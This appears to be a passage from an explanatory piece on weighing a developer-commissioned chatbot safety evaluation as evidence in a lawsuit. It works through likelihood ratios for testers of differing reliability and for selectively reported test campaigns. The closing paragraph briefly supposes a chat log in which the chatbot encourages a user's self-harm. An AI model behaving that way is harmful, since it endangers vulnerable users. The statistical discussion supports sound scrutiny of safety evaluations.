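It should carry almost no weight. Suppose the firm had the weak testers from the earlier example, who find harm in 20% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, and the lawyers would have shown the best of three campaigns. A clean result would then be 0.99 times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. A juror who thought the chatbot 80% likely to be unsafe would still put the probability at about 80%. Allowing for the wrong version would weaken the evidence further.

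Even with most of the safeguards, the developer still ordered the test for the lawsuit, it has not been peer reviewed, and the testers know who hired them. But the family helped choose the prompts, has seen every run and can repeat it, so a judge in either court should admit the testimony. The tester could tell the jury that the version the relative used gave no harmful reply in 520 attempts, and that the same testers usually find harm when it is there.

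The jury should then give the result close to the weight of an identical test by a disinterested laboratory. If the testers find harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones, the likelihood ratio for a finding of no harm is 0.11. A juror who started at even odds would then put the probability that the chatbot is unsafe at 10%. If the testers' true success rate is 61%, the lowest rate plausibly consistent with nine successes out of ten, the ratio is about 0.44 and the probability is 30%. Testing more control models would narrow that range far more than arguing about who paid for the evaluation.

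The family may still tell the jury that the developer commissioned the evaluation and point to its remaining gaps. They may also have their relative's chat log. If the log shows the chatbot encouraging self-harm, even a fully trusted evaluation is evidence only of how often that happens.
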